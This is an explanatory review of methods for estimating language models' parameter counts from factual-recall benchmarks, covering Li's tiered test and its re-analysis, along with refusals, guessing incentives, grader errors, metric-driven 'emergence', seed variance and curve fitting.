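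Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six models, called landmarks, that range from Qwen 2.5 0.5B to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if Qwen3 32B answers it correctly and the next landmark down, Qwen 2.5 7B, does not. The seventh tier contains the questions that none of the six answered correctly. This procedure inflates the landmarks' scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets 94% on the sixth tier, which by design contains questions it had answered correctly, so Li leaves it out of the size estimates. The five open landmarks stay in the fit, but predicting each model from a line fitted to the others gives nearly the same R² (0.907 instead of 0.910).

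A further model, Gemini 3 Flash, grades the answers. The line fitted to the 93 open models is

accuracy = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀ N

with N in billions of parameters. Li had already excluded models that refused abnormally often or that post-training seemed to have damaged. Leaving out models because they score badly for their size makes any line look tighter. In another part of the paper, Li fits 100 open models and gets a slope of 14.9 and an R² of only 0.81, probably because some of the excluded models are back in.

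### From a score to a size

To estimate the size of a commercial model, Li solves the equation for N:

N = 10^((accuracy − 24.2) / 15.9)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives an estimate of about 4.7 trillion parameters. The method is fragile because the estimate grows exponentially with accuracy. An error of 5 points in accuracy multiplies or divides the estimate by 10^(5/15.9), or about 2.1, so a score of 87.6% would have given 9.7 trillion parameters and a score of 77.6% would have given 2.3 trillion.

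Errors of that size are common. When Li predicted each open model's size from the other 92, half of the predictions were off by a factor of more than 1.48, and 14% by a factor of more than 3. The 90% prediction band runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times it, which corresponds to 8 points of accuracy either way.

### The floor under the tier scores

The first version of the paper, from spring 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, and the number spread quickly online. Sturgeon and Chan then reran Li's code and found two serious problems.

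That version scored a correct answer as 1, a refusal as 0 and a wrong answer as −1. If a small model gets 10 of the 200 questions in a hard tier right, gets 150 wrong and declines 40, its score for the tier is (10 − 150) / 200, or −70%. According to the paper, such negative scores were left unchanged, but the code replaced them with zero. In this example, the replacement adds 10 points to the model's seven-tier average. Large models give fewer wrong answers, so the replacement raises their averages much less. It therefore flattened the line relating score to model size, so that a high score corresponded to a far larger model.

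Without the floor, the slope went from 14.7 to about 28 points per tenfold increase, R² fell from 0.917 to 0.815, and the prediction band widened from a factor of 3.0 to 5.7. Sturgeon and Chan also removed 131 questions, about 9% of the total, that were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers. With both changes, the estimate for GPT-5.5 dropped to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a band from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 40.8 trillion to 4.7 trillion. Some estimates rose. The one for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, went from 424 billion in Li's first version to 760 billion in the corrected one.

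Sturgeon and Chan don't treat 1.5 trillion as the true figure, and the scoring rule that produces it fits the open models worse than the rule it replaced. Li replied with a table of alternatives and conceded that the spread was too wide to support any single estimate. Li also conceded that AI agents had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, without review. The estimates below are in trillions of parameters.

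| Penalty for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | Models fitted | R² | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no effect | all 89 | 0.908 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 15.1 |
| 0.5 | yes | all 89 | 0.920 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 26.7 |
| 0.5 | no | all 89 | 0.878 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| 1 | yes | all 89 | 0.917 | 8.8 | 3.6 | 40.8 |
| 1 | no | all 89 | 0.784 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| 0 | no effect | 37 mixture-of-experts | 0.673 | 10.4 | 2.0 | 22.1 |
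| 0.5 | yes | 37 mixture-of-experts | 0.777 | 8.4 | 2.9 | 26.9 |
| 0.5 | no | 37 mixture-of-experts | 0.826 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 12.3 |
| 1 | yes | 37 mixture-of-experts | 0.792 | 7.8 | 3.4 | 33.2 |
| 1 | no | 37 mixture-of-experts | 0.802 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 9.1 |

The fourth row uses the original method. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is 8.8 trillion rather than the headline 9.7 trillion because the headline figure came from the model's higher-scoring thinking mode. Across the ten rows, the estimate for GPT-5.5 varies more than fivefold. R² doesn't help much in choosing among the rows, since it is almost the same in the first, second and fourth, where the estimates for Gemini 3.1 Pro range from 15 to 41 trillion.

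The revised paper drops the penalty, which makes the floor irrelevant, and removes 89 faulty questions, leaving 1,311. It estimates GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a band of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The first row of the table used the same scoring rule and gave 7.6 trillion. Removing the faulty questions moved individual estimates by less than 5%, so most of the drop must come from something else, perhaps the slightly different set of models in the fit. The band reflects only the scatter around one fitted line. It does not account for the choice of scoring rule or for the sample having just two kinds of open model with a trillion parameters or more.

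### What survived the re-analysis

Accuracy still rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of parameter count, whichever scoring rule is used. The slope is much less robust, since it nearly doubled when the floor was removed.

In the revised paper, total parameters still predict accuracy better than active parameters among mixture-of-experts models, explaining 67% of the variance compared with 41%. Sturgeon and Chan add that this gap overstates the difference, because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range by itself lowers R². The typical error in predicting a model's size was only about 13% larger for active parameters than for total parameters.

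The third surviving result is that newer open models don't seem to have more factual knowledge than older ones of the same size, contrary to what the Densing Law would predict if it applied to facts. Li estimates a gain of 0.13 points per month at fixed size, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Sturgeon and Chan got similar results after allowing for differences between developers and between families, and after dropping the thinking modes and the open landmarks. But the top of Li's interval is about 4 points a year, roughly what a model would gain from having 1.9 times the parameters, so the data are weaker evidence against slow progress than against rapid progress. If newer models also refuse more often, the estimate could understate the gain.

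### Faulty questions and graders

Questions with wrong reference answers accumulate in the hardest tier, because every model that knows the right answer is marked wrong and the question looks like one that no model can answer. Li's audit found that Wikidata gave the wrong founding year for a medical college in Pakistan, listed companies at headquarters they had left, and credited sculptures to the foundry that cast them. After Li corrected five such answers and retested the landmarks, all five questions moved from the seventh tier to the fifth.

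Ambiguous questions cause a similar error. "In what year was Putnam founded?" could refer to a town in Connecticut or to a county. Sturgeon and Chan flagged a quarter of the questions about researchers because at least two well-cited people shared the name. Such faults lower large models' scores the most, since small models would have missed the questions anyway, so the measured slope is too shallow.

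The same problems affect better-known tests such as OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions released in 2024. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports that the set contained wrong reference answers and was heavily skewed towards certain topics. It offers a cleaned version with 1,000 questions and improved instructions for the grader.

Graders make mistakes of their own. If a grader accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share h of right ones, then

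measured accuracy = f + (1 − f − h) × true accuracy

With both error rates at 5%, a true slope of 15.9 points comes out as 14.3. Error rates that are the same for every model can only flatten the slope, but rates that differ between models can steepen or flatten it. The rates might well differ with size if larger models write longer or more careful answers.

Li's manual audit put the error rate of Gemini 3 Flash at only 0.1% to 0.2%, but the marking scheme can still favour some styles of answer. On the researcher questions, a model gets half marks for naming the right field and full marks for adding a correct detail. Sturgeon and Chan found that Anthropic's models earned full marks about 16 percentage points more often than the typical developer's, perhaps because they tend to cite evidence at length. If those answers would otherwise have earned half marks, the difference adds 8 points on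 the researcher questions, which make up a quarter of the test, and 2 points overall, enough to raise a size estimate by a third.

Other tests handle doubtful cases differently. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) lets its grader answer "unknown" when it can't tell whether a reply matches the reference, and averages three gradings of each reply. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) have a category for answers that are nearly right but not precise enough, such as "25" where the reference is 24.8. They tried several models as graders and chose the one that agreed best with human marking.

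### Refusals

Two models can have similar accuracy on Li's test but differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining. Gemma 3 27B scored 46.5% and Hermes 3, with 405 billion parameters, scored 45.6%. On the fourth tier, Gemma answered 36% of the questions correctly and the other 64% incorrectly, while Hermes answered 40% correctly, 4% incorrectly and declined the rest. Li's line gives Hermes 22 billion parameters, about a twentieth of its real size.

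In the best-known example, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% overall and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. Refusals on the fifth tier rose from 15% to 85%. Based on the line alone, Sonnet 4 would be about 1/22 the size of 3.7 Sonnet. Li suggests that most of the gap comes from a change in refusal policy.

That is plausible, but the refusals cannot prove it, because Sonnet 4 could have known none, some or all of the answers it withheld. Its predecessor's success shows only that a different model had those facts. A researcher also cannot assume that Sonnet 4 would do as well on the questions it declined as on the few it answered, because a cautious model answers the ones it is surest of.

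Comparing two modes of the same model gives firmer evidence, since the weights don't change. Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which Li calls thinking mode. The table gives results with and without it. The last column is what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers from the total, so it is approximate.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Fifth tier: right | Wrong | Declined |
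|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.6% | 77% | 8% | 15% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 61.6% | 48% | 2% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.1% | 15% | 1% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 57.4% | 34% | 2% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 56.1% | 25% | 1% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 70.7% | 71% | 6% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.1% | 34% | 2% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, thinking | 77.3% | 84% | 12% | 4% |

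When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned first, its score on this tier fell by 29 points and its refusals more than tripled. Evidently, it could produce many of the answers it declined to give. Sonnet 4 correctly answered at least another 19% of the questions when it reasoned first, so its score without thinking understated its knowledge. It is unknown how many more answers it withheld.

Refusals distort the slope only if they vary with size, and Li's results make it possible to check this. The revised paper rescored the same answers with several penalties and no floor:

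| Penalty for a wrong answer | Slope (points per tenfold) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9 |
| 0.5 | 22.7 |
| 1 | 29.5 |
| 2 | 43.2 |

Each extra point of penalty adds about 13.6 to the slope, so the share of wrong answers must fall by about 13.6 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Correct answers rise by 15.9 points, and the three shares add up to 100%, so refusals fall by only about 2 points (ignoring half marks). Among these 93 models, refusals therefore explain much of the scatter around the line but little of its slope. This conclusion is weaker because Li had already removed the most extreme refusers, and because an equal refusal rate lowers a large model's score more than a small one's, since the large model could have answered more of the questions it declines.

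Refusal habits vary much more by developer and generation. On the three hardest tiers, when GPT-4.1 didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer rather than declining at least 98% of the time. The figure was 3% to 4% for the small GPT-5 models, 89% to 97% for Google's smaller Gemma models, and 11% on average for Anthropic's models. A comparison of a few models from different developers could easily pair large models that often decline with small ones that rarely do, or the reverse.

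### Rewards for guessing

When wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing can only help a model's score. On the seventh tier of Li's test, SmolLM2-360M, a tiny model that never declined a question there, scored 18%, compared with 20% for GPT-5.5 and 5% for Claude Opus 4.8. It most likely earned many of its marks by naming common research fields, which received half credit. Li's line gives a size estimate for SmolLM2-360M that is five times its real size.

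Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that declining to answer is never the best choice when only correct answers earn marks. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong scoring, with no credit for answering "I don't know". They argue that such scoring encourages developers to produce models that guess.

Penalizing wrong answers makes declining the better choice when confidence is low. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses m points and declining earns nothing, then an answer with a probability p of being right earns p − m × (1 − p) on average. Answering therefore beats declining only when p is greater than m / (1 + m), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question, because otherwise a model's score depends on how well its tendency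 to answer or decline happens to suit a rule it was never given.

Li's test has this weakness. Its researcher questions include an instruction to admit not knowing who the person is, but the revised scoring gives no credit for doing so, so a model that follows the instruction scores lower than one that ignores it.

SimpleQA takes a middle course by sorting answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. In the version of the grading instructions that *Cortex* (2026) prints, "not attempted" covers refusals, admissions of ignorance and replies too vague to make a factual claim. *The FACTS Leaderboard* builds on SimpleQA's scheme and reports plain accuracy, accuracy on attempted questions, and an F1 score that combines the two. Plain accuracy rewards guessing, and accuracy on attempted questions rewards caution. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, which for n questions, a attempts and c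 correct answers works out to

F1 = 2c / (n + a)

Answering one more question raises a model's F1 whenever its chance of being right is more than half its current F1. A model with an F1 of 0.7 should therefore answer only when it is more than 35% confident, while one with an F1 of 0.1 gains by guessing even when it is only 6% confident. F1 thus rewards weak models, which are usually the small ones, for guessing at lower confidence.

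AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, asks 6,000 questions on 42 professional and academic topics. It tells models to answer only if they are confident, without stating the penalty, and then computes

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had an accuracy of 39% in late 2025, the highest at the time. When they failed to answer correctly, Grok 4 gave a wrong answer 64% of the time and GPT-5 81%, so their indexes were roughly 0 and −10. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest index, 4.8, despite an accuracy of 36%. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 36.

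Accuracy on the test has since risen, and Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 57%. The lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis reports is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, so a model can keep it low by declining to answer almost every question. It measures caution, so a study of how knowledge varies with size can't use it in place of accuracy. If an index combines the two measures, its slope against model size reflects both knowledge and caution.

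### Thinking mode and served copies

Li compared 30 models with and without thinking. Thinking raised accuracy in 18 of them. The average change was +2.3 points, and individual changes ranged from −11.0 to +17.3. The benefit was greatest on the middle difficulty tiers and vanished on the hardest, so Li concludes that thinking helps a model retrieve facts it has stored but can't add new ones.

The two largest gains look more like the result of attempting more questions than of better retrieval. With thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted 96% of the fifth-tier questions, up from about 36%, and Claude Opus 4.1 attempted 77%, up from 26%. For both models, the share of attempts that were correct fell slightly. If thinking had mainly improved retrieval, that share should have held steady or risen. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but the line gives an estimate of 181 billion without thinking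 and 2.2 trillion with it.

Thinking would bias the slope if mostly large models used it. This doesn't seem to have happened among Li's dense models, where the slope was 15.1 points for all 52 and 15.0 for the 42 that did not use thinking. For each commercial model, however, Li reports the mode with the higher score, which raises the size estimate.

Researchers may also test a copy of a model that differs from the one its developer released. Li reached some models through OpenRouter, an online service for models from many companies, and ran others locally with Ollama. A hosting company may quantize a model to save memory. If Li ran mainly the small models locally and accepted Ollama's 4-bit defaults, quantization could have lowered their scores and steepened the line. Li doesn't report the precision of each copy.

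Hosted models can also give different answers to the same question, even at settings meant to prevent this, because of how providers batch requests. Li asked each question once, so the size of this effect is unknown. Technical failures can also be mistaken for refusals. Li's code turned a failed request into an empty answer, which the grader counted as a refusal. Chan's OpenRouter credit ran out partway through a test of GPT-4o mini, and the model appeared to refuse everything from the fourth tier on.

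### Base and post-trained versions

Base models largely avoid the problem of refusals, because a researcher can give them an unfinished sentence such as "The capital of Hungary is" and check the next words. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, did this with six kinds of fact, including capitals, authors and company founders. Accuracy rose from 13% to 53% between the 160-million and 12-billion Pythia models, or about 21 points per tenfold increase in parameters. It rose from 28% to 64% between the 0.6-billion and 14-billion Qwen3 base models, or about 26 points per tenfold increase. The growth of recall with size is therefore not a by-product of post-training, although the questions differ too much from Li's to compare the slopes directly.

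Post-training can change a model's answers even when the model doesn't refuse. In their main experiment, Fouilhé and colleagues put a false statement before the question, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and recorded how often the model still gave the true answer. Post-training lowered that share by 13 points on average in Qwen3. In Ministral 3, it raised the share by 21 points in the instruction-following version and lowered it by 5 in the reasoning version. For some kinds of fact, it raised the share at some sizes and lowered it at others within the same family. Changing the wording of the question moved the share by as much as 95 points in Qwen3-14B. The experiment measures whether a model answers from memory rather than from the prompt, so the figures don't apply to ordinary questions, but they show that post-training doesn't necessarily shift every size by the same amount.

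Post-training also affects how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results showing that the probabilities GPT-4 gave to its multiple-choice answers closely matched how often they were right before reinforcement learning, but much less closely afterwards. A rule such as "answer only above 50% confidence" may therefore suit base models better than the post-trained models that most tests use.

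In one case in Li's results, further training seems to have hidden a great deal of a model's knowledge. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 58.9%, while a version trained further by another developer, Nex AGI, scored 38.4%. On the fourth tier, Nex AGI's version got 22% right and only 4% wrong, and declined most of the rest. Its size estimated from the line is 8 billion parameters, though it has 671 billion.

The safest way to study the effect of size is to test the base version of every model with unfinished sentences and the post-trained version with ordinary questions, and to report the shares of right, wrong and declined answers separately. Readers can then apply any penalty they like. Repeating the test with an instruction to guess when unsure would reveal some of the knowledge that refusals hide, although some of the additional right answers would be lucky guesses.

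## Metrics, question difficulty and chance variation

As models get larger, the probability they assign to the right answer usually rises gradually. Accuracy counts each answer as either right or wrong, so a gradual rise in probability can appear as a flat line followed by a jump. Two researchers can therefore report different slopes from the same models' outputs if one measures probability and the other measures accuracy.

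### Gradual gains that look sudden

Researchers use the term "emergent abilities" for skills that seem absent in small models and appear abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the scoring rule often creates the jump. They start from a loss per token that falls smoothly with parameter count, where c and α are constants and α is negative:

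loss = (N / c)^α

The probability of getting one token right is then exp(−loss). If the right answer has L tokens and the grader requires all of them, accuracy is roughly

accuracy = exp(−L × loss)

The table applies this to invented models whose loss is 1 at 0.1 billion parameters and halves with every tenfold increase.

| Parameters | One-token answers right | Five-token answers right | Wrong tokens per five-token answer |
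|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 1 billion | 61% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 10 billion | 78% | 29% | 1.1 |
| 100 billion | 88% | 54% | 0.6 |

As the models grow, the gains shrink on one-token answers (24, 17 and 10 points) but increase on five-token answers (8, 20 and 25 points), although the loss is the same for both. A short test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 0.7% would score zero about half the time and seem to lack the skill.

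Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy appeared to jump as the models got larger, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. When they used more test problems, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, relied on one of two all-or-nothing scores: whether the answer exactly matched the reference, or whether the model gave the correct option the highest probability.

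The formula assumes that the tokens of an answer are independent, which is more accurate for arithmetic than for names. Once a model has produced the first token of "Tchaikovsky", the rest are nearly certain, so a long name is not much harder than a short one. Years and quantities are closer to arithmetic.

Continuous scoring can show that a jump came from the scoring rule, but some jumps remain under continuous scoring, and it can't explain those. Du and colleagues found that the probability of the correct option on MMLU and on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, began to rise only after pretraining loss had fallen below a threshold. That threshold may mark the point where models learn to answer by letter, since fine-tuning can shift late gains of this kind. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points to further jumps under continuous scores in tasks such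 as modular arithmetic. It also objects that the formula Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used to detect jumps would miss the jump in a model family that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The way models allocate capacity plausibly explains the sudden recall of imaginary biographies in Gu and colleagues' experiments.

### Wrong options

Multiple-choice accuracy is also irregular because it depends on how a model spreads probability across the wrong options, an effect Schaeffer and colleagues studied in their 2024 paper on predicting benchmark scores. If a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4 and the other three 0.2 each, it gets the question right. If it still gives the correct option 0.4 but puts the remaining 0.6 on a single wrong option, it gets the question wrong.

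A model can therefore learn more about a fact and still score worse on it. Asked for the capital of Australia, for example, a small model might give Canberra 10% and Sydney 8%, while a larger one gives Canberra 20% and Sydney 25%. The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability but gets the question wrong. In the 2024 experiments, the probabilities of right and wrong options both tended to rise with compute, but the probability on the wrong options varied by orders of magnitude for a given probability on the right one.

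Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because a shift in probability between two wrong options matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, doesn't remove it either, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. The log-probability of the correct answer avoids this dependence. Researchers can report it alongside accuracy but not as a replacement, because log-probability can improve without the model answering any more questions correctly.

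### The mix of easy and rare facts

Even with a perfect scoring rule, the slope depends on which facts a test covers. Take two kinds of fact, easy and rare, and let accuracy on each follow a logistic (S-shaped) curve in the logarithm of parameter count:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−3 × (log₁₀ N − log₁₀ M)))

M is the number of parameters at which a model answers half the questions correctly, here 1 billion for easy facts and 1,000 billion for rare ones. The table shows the gain in points on two tests that differ only in their mix of easy and rare facts.

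| Increase in parameters | 90% easy facts | 10% easy facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion to 10 billion | 41 | 5 |
| 10 billion to 100 billion | 4 | 4 |
| 100 billion to 1,000 billion | 5 | 41 |

Between models of 1 and 10 billion parameters, scores could rise by 41 points on one test and 5 on another. Between models of 100 and 1,000 billion parameters, those gains would be reversed. Over the whole range, scores on each test rise by 50 points, or about 17 per tenfold increase in parameters. A line through the smallest and largest models would therefore have the same slope for both tests, but it wouldn't show how scores on either test change with scale.

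Real tests mix questions of different difficulty, which smooths these steps. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, note that a benchmark's trend is a sum of different trends on its individual questions, so it depends heavily on which questions the benchmark contains. Across Li's tiers of obscurity, for example, slopes range from 2 to 30 points. Researchers should therefore break a slope down by difficulty or, where the training text is public, by fact frequency. They should not group questions using the answers of the models under study, because the grouping itself would then affect the slopes.

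### Sampling error

The questions in a test are a sample of those the researcher could have asked, and a different sample would give a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. For n independent questions and an accuracy of p,

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 50%, this is 1.6 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 3 points either way. For the difference between models A and B, the formula is

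standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between their scores across questions. If both models score about 50%, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points when r is 0 and 1.6 points when r is 0.5.

The main reason to use the same questions for every model size is that an unlucky draw of hard questions lowers both models' scores, so subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the bad luck. With a separate random set for each model, nothing cancels, and a researcher would need 2,000 questions per model to get the error in the difference down to 1.6 points. Separate sets may also differ in difficulty because of how they were chosen, and adding more questions of the same kind won't fix that.

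Pairing helps most when the models have similar ability. If a small model gets 10% of the questions right and a large one 90%, the correlation r between their scores can't exceed 0.11, even if the large model answers everything the small one does. But sampling error hardly matters when the difference is that large. Precision matters more for neighbouring sizes, because the slope is the difference in accuracy divided by the difference in log₁₀ N. An error of 1.6 points in the accuracy difference becomes an error of 1.6 points in the slope if the models are a factor of ten apart in size, and about 5 points if they are a factor of two apart.

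These formulas assume the questions are independent. Miller shows that on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. A factual test that asks ten questions about each person, or words each question five ways, also violates this assumption. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small.

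Scores also vary by chance because a model that picks its words at random according to their probabilities can get a question right once and wrong the next time. In one of Miller's examples, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, this randomness accounts for two thirds of the variance in the score. Asking each question four times would halve the total variance.

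### Differences between training runs

Testing models on more questions can't remove the chance variation that comes from training. Two runs with the same settings produce different models if they start from different random weights or process the text in a different order. A number called the seed controls these random choices. Most model suites, including the original Pythia, have one run per size, so researchers can't use them to separate the effect of size from chance variation between runs.

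van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added nine new runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For most sizes and tests, accuracy differed little between seeds. But two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden spikes in loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. If a one-run suite happened to include one of these, its largest model would look too weak and the slope would be too flat. A researcher with a single run can at least inspect its loss curve for spikes.

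Results were less consistent across seeds on individual questions than on average accuracy. Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was about 0.5 between runs of the same size. Using several seeds is therefore more important for claims that models learn a particular fact at a particular size than for claims about average accuracy. The tests covered school science and common sense but not recall without answer options, and no model in the suite has more than 410 million parameters.

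In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the random seed that set the starting weights. The table gives the standard deviation of scores between seeds and the standard error from sampling questions, calculated by dividing the paper's 95% margin of error by 1.96.

| Test | Mean accuracy | Between seeds (points) | From sampling questions (points) |
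|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 42.7% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Natural Questions | 16.4% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| MMLU, letters | 25.9% | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, cloze | 37.5% | 0.22 | 0.40 |

For both trivia tests, the standard deviation between seeds is about as large as the standard error from the limited number of questions, so an error bar based only on the number of questions leaves out about half the variance. Madaan and colleagues point out that the variation between seeds is generally smaller than the 95% margin, but that margin is almost two standard errors wide.

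If scores at two model sizes each have a standard deviation of 0.45 points between seeds, the difference between single runs has a standard error of 0.64 points. This is small compared with Pythia's slope of about 21 points per tenfold increase in parameters on simple factual prompts. It matters more for the shape of the curve between neighbouring sizes. When they differ by a factor of two in parameters, a standard error of 0.64 points in the difference gives the slope a standard error of 2.1 points per tenfold increase.

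Seeds may matter far more near a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that small models trained on addition fell into two groups depending on the seed, even on a continuous score. A study with only one run per size could therefore place a jump at the wrong size. It is unknown whether rare facts behave the same way, but the sharp thresholds in Gu and colleagues' experiments make this worth testing.

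### Signal and noise in benchmarks

Researchers can rarely afford to train ten models of every size. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders, then compared the spread in their scores with the variation between the last few checkpoints of a single run. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between models also varied more between checkpoints (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). Researchers can therefore estimate from one run which benchmarks are noisy, but a run that went wrong from the start may still have steady scores at the end.

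For each benchmark, Heineman and colleagues defined

- signal: the difference between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar compute, divided by the mean score
- noise: the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, divided by its mean

Small models' results more accurately predicted which of two training corpora would be better for a 1-billion-parameter model when the benchmark had more signal relative to noise (R² of 0.63). Forecasts of a 13-billion-parameter model's score also tended to be less accurate on noisier benchmarks (R² of 0.43).

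Replacing accuracy with the bits per byte of the correct answer can reduce the noise. On TriviaQA, this raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 27.9 to 61.8 and cut the error in forecasting the 13-billion-parameter model from 2.5% to 0.5%. But on Jeopardy, another set of trivia questions, the forecast error rose from 3.5% to 18.6%. A second set of results in the same paper gives bits-per-byte errors of 2.3% for TriviaQA and 0.6% for Jeopardy, so TriviaQA has the larger error there. The error in forecasting a single model therefore appears to be an unreliable measure of how well a method works.

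Another remedy is to drop noisy questions. A selection of 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects had a better ratio than the full test and made predictions about training corpora 2.6% more accurate. Many of the discarded subjects had flaws. Of the 20 subjects with wrong labels in at least 5% of questions, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. In a study of size, however, this kind of selection is risky, because keeping the questions that best separate small models from large ones will inflate the slope.

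### How often accuracy follows a regular curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They tested whether accuracy improved along a simple curve as loss on general text fell, which would let researchers forecast the accuracy of large models from that of small ones. It did on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, accuracy got worse, rose and fell, showed no trend, varied too much to tell whether there was a trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

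The setup also affected the shape of the accuracy curves. On CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, accuracy rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' models but improved cleanly in the DataDecide models. One difference was that the earlier study used fewer answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the DataDecide models showed no trend, probably because their losses covered too narrow a range. Flat accuracy across a few similar model sizes is therefore weak evidence that size doesn't matter.

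The 39% figure comes from one collection of tasks and models, and its definition of "irregular" includes a flat stretch followed by a jump, even where an S-shaped curve would fit. It shouldn't be read as the chance that a factual test will follow a regular trend.

Krajewski and colleagues got much more regular results with a carefully matched design. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on one data mixture at 20 tokens per parameter and tested them on twelve benchmarks, including TriviaQA. After rescaling accuracy so that random guessing scored zero, they fitted

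−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

to the smaller runs, where C is training compute. The curve predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute with an average error of 2 points. This suggests that much of the irregularity elsewhere comes from noise, scores near chance and differences in setup. Krajewski and colleagues had left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, and they warn that forecasts can fail below a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, so 6.7 times the compute means only 2.6 times the parameters.

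### Choosing a curve and extending it

Most studies of size and knowledge fit either a straight line in log N or a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve such as the logistic. Fitting a line requires estimating two numbers, a starting level and a slope. A sigmoid requires a midpoint and a steepness, plus a floor and a ceiling unless the researcher fixes them in advance. The floor is the accuracy of guessing, and faulty questions can put the ceiling below 100%. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a more elaborate sigmoid that stays flat up to some size before rising. Three or four models provide too few points to estimate so many numbers.

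Three hypothetical models with 1, 3.2 and 10 billion parameters score 30%, 40% and 50%. The table compares three curves that pass exactly through the first and last scores.

| Curve | At 3.2 billion | At 100 billion | At 1,000 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Sigmoid with a ceiling of 100% | 40% | 70% | 84% |
| Sigmoid with a ceiling of 60% | 41% | 58% | 60% |

The curves differ by less than the sampling error of a 1,000-question test at the middle size, but by up to 30 points at 1,000 billion parameters. The straight line also reaches an impossible 110% at 10,000 billion. A sigmoid stays below 100%, but that alone doesn't make it safer, because its forecast depends on a ceiling that can't be determined from the small models.

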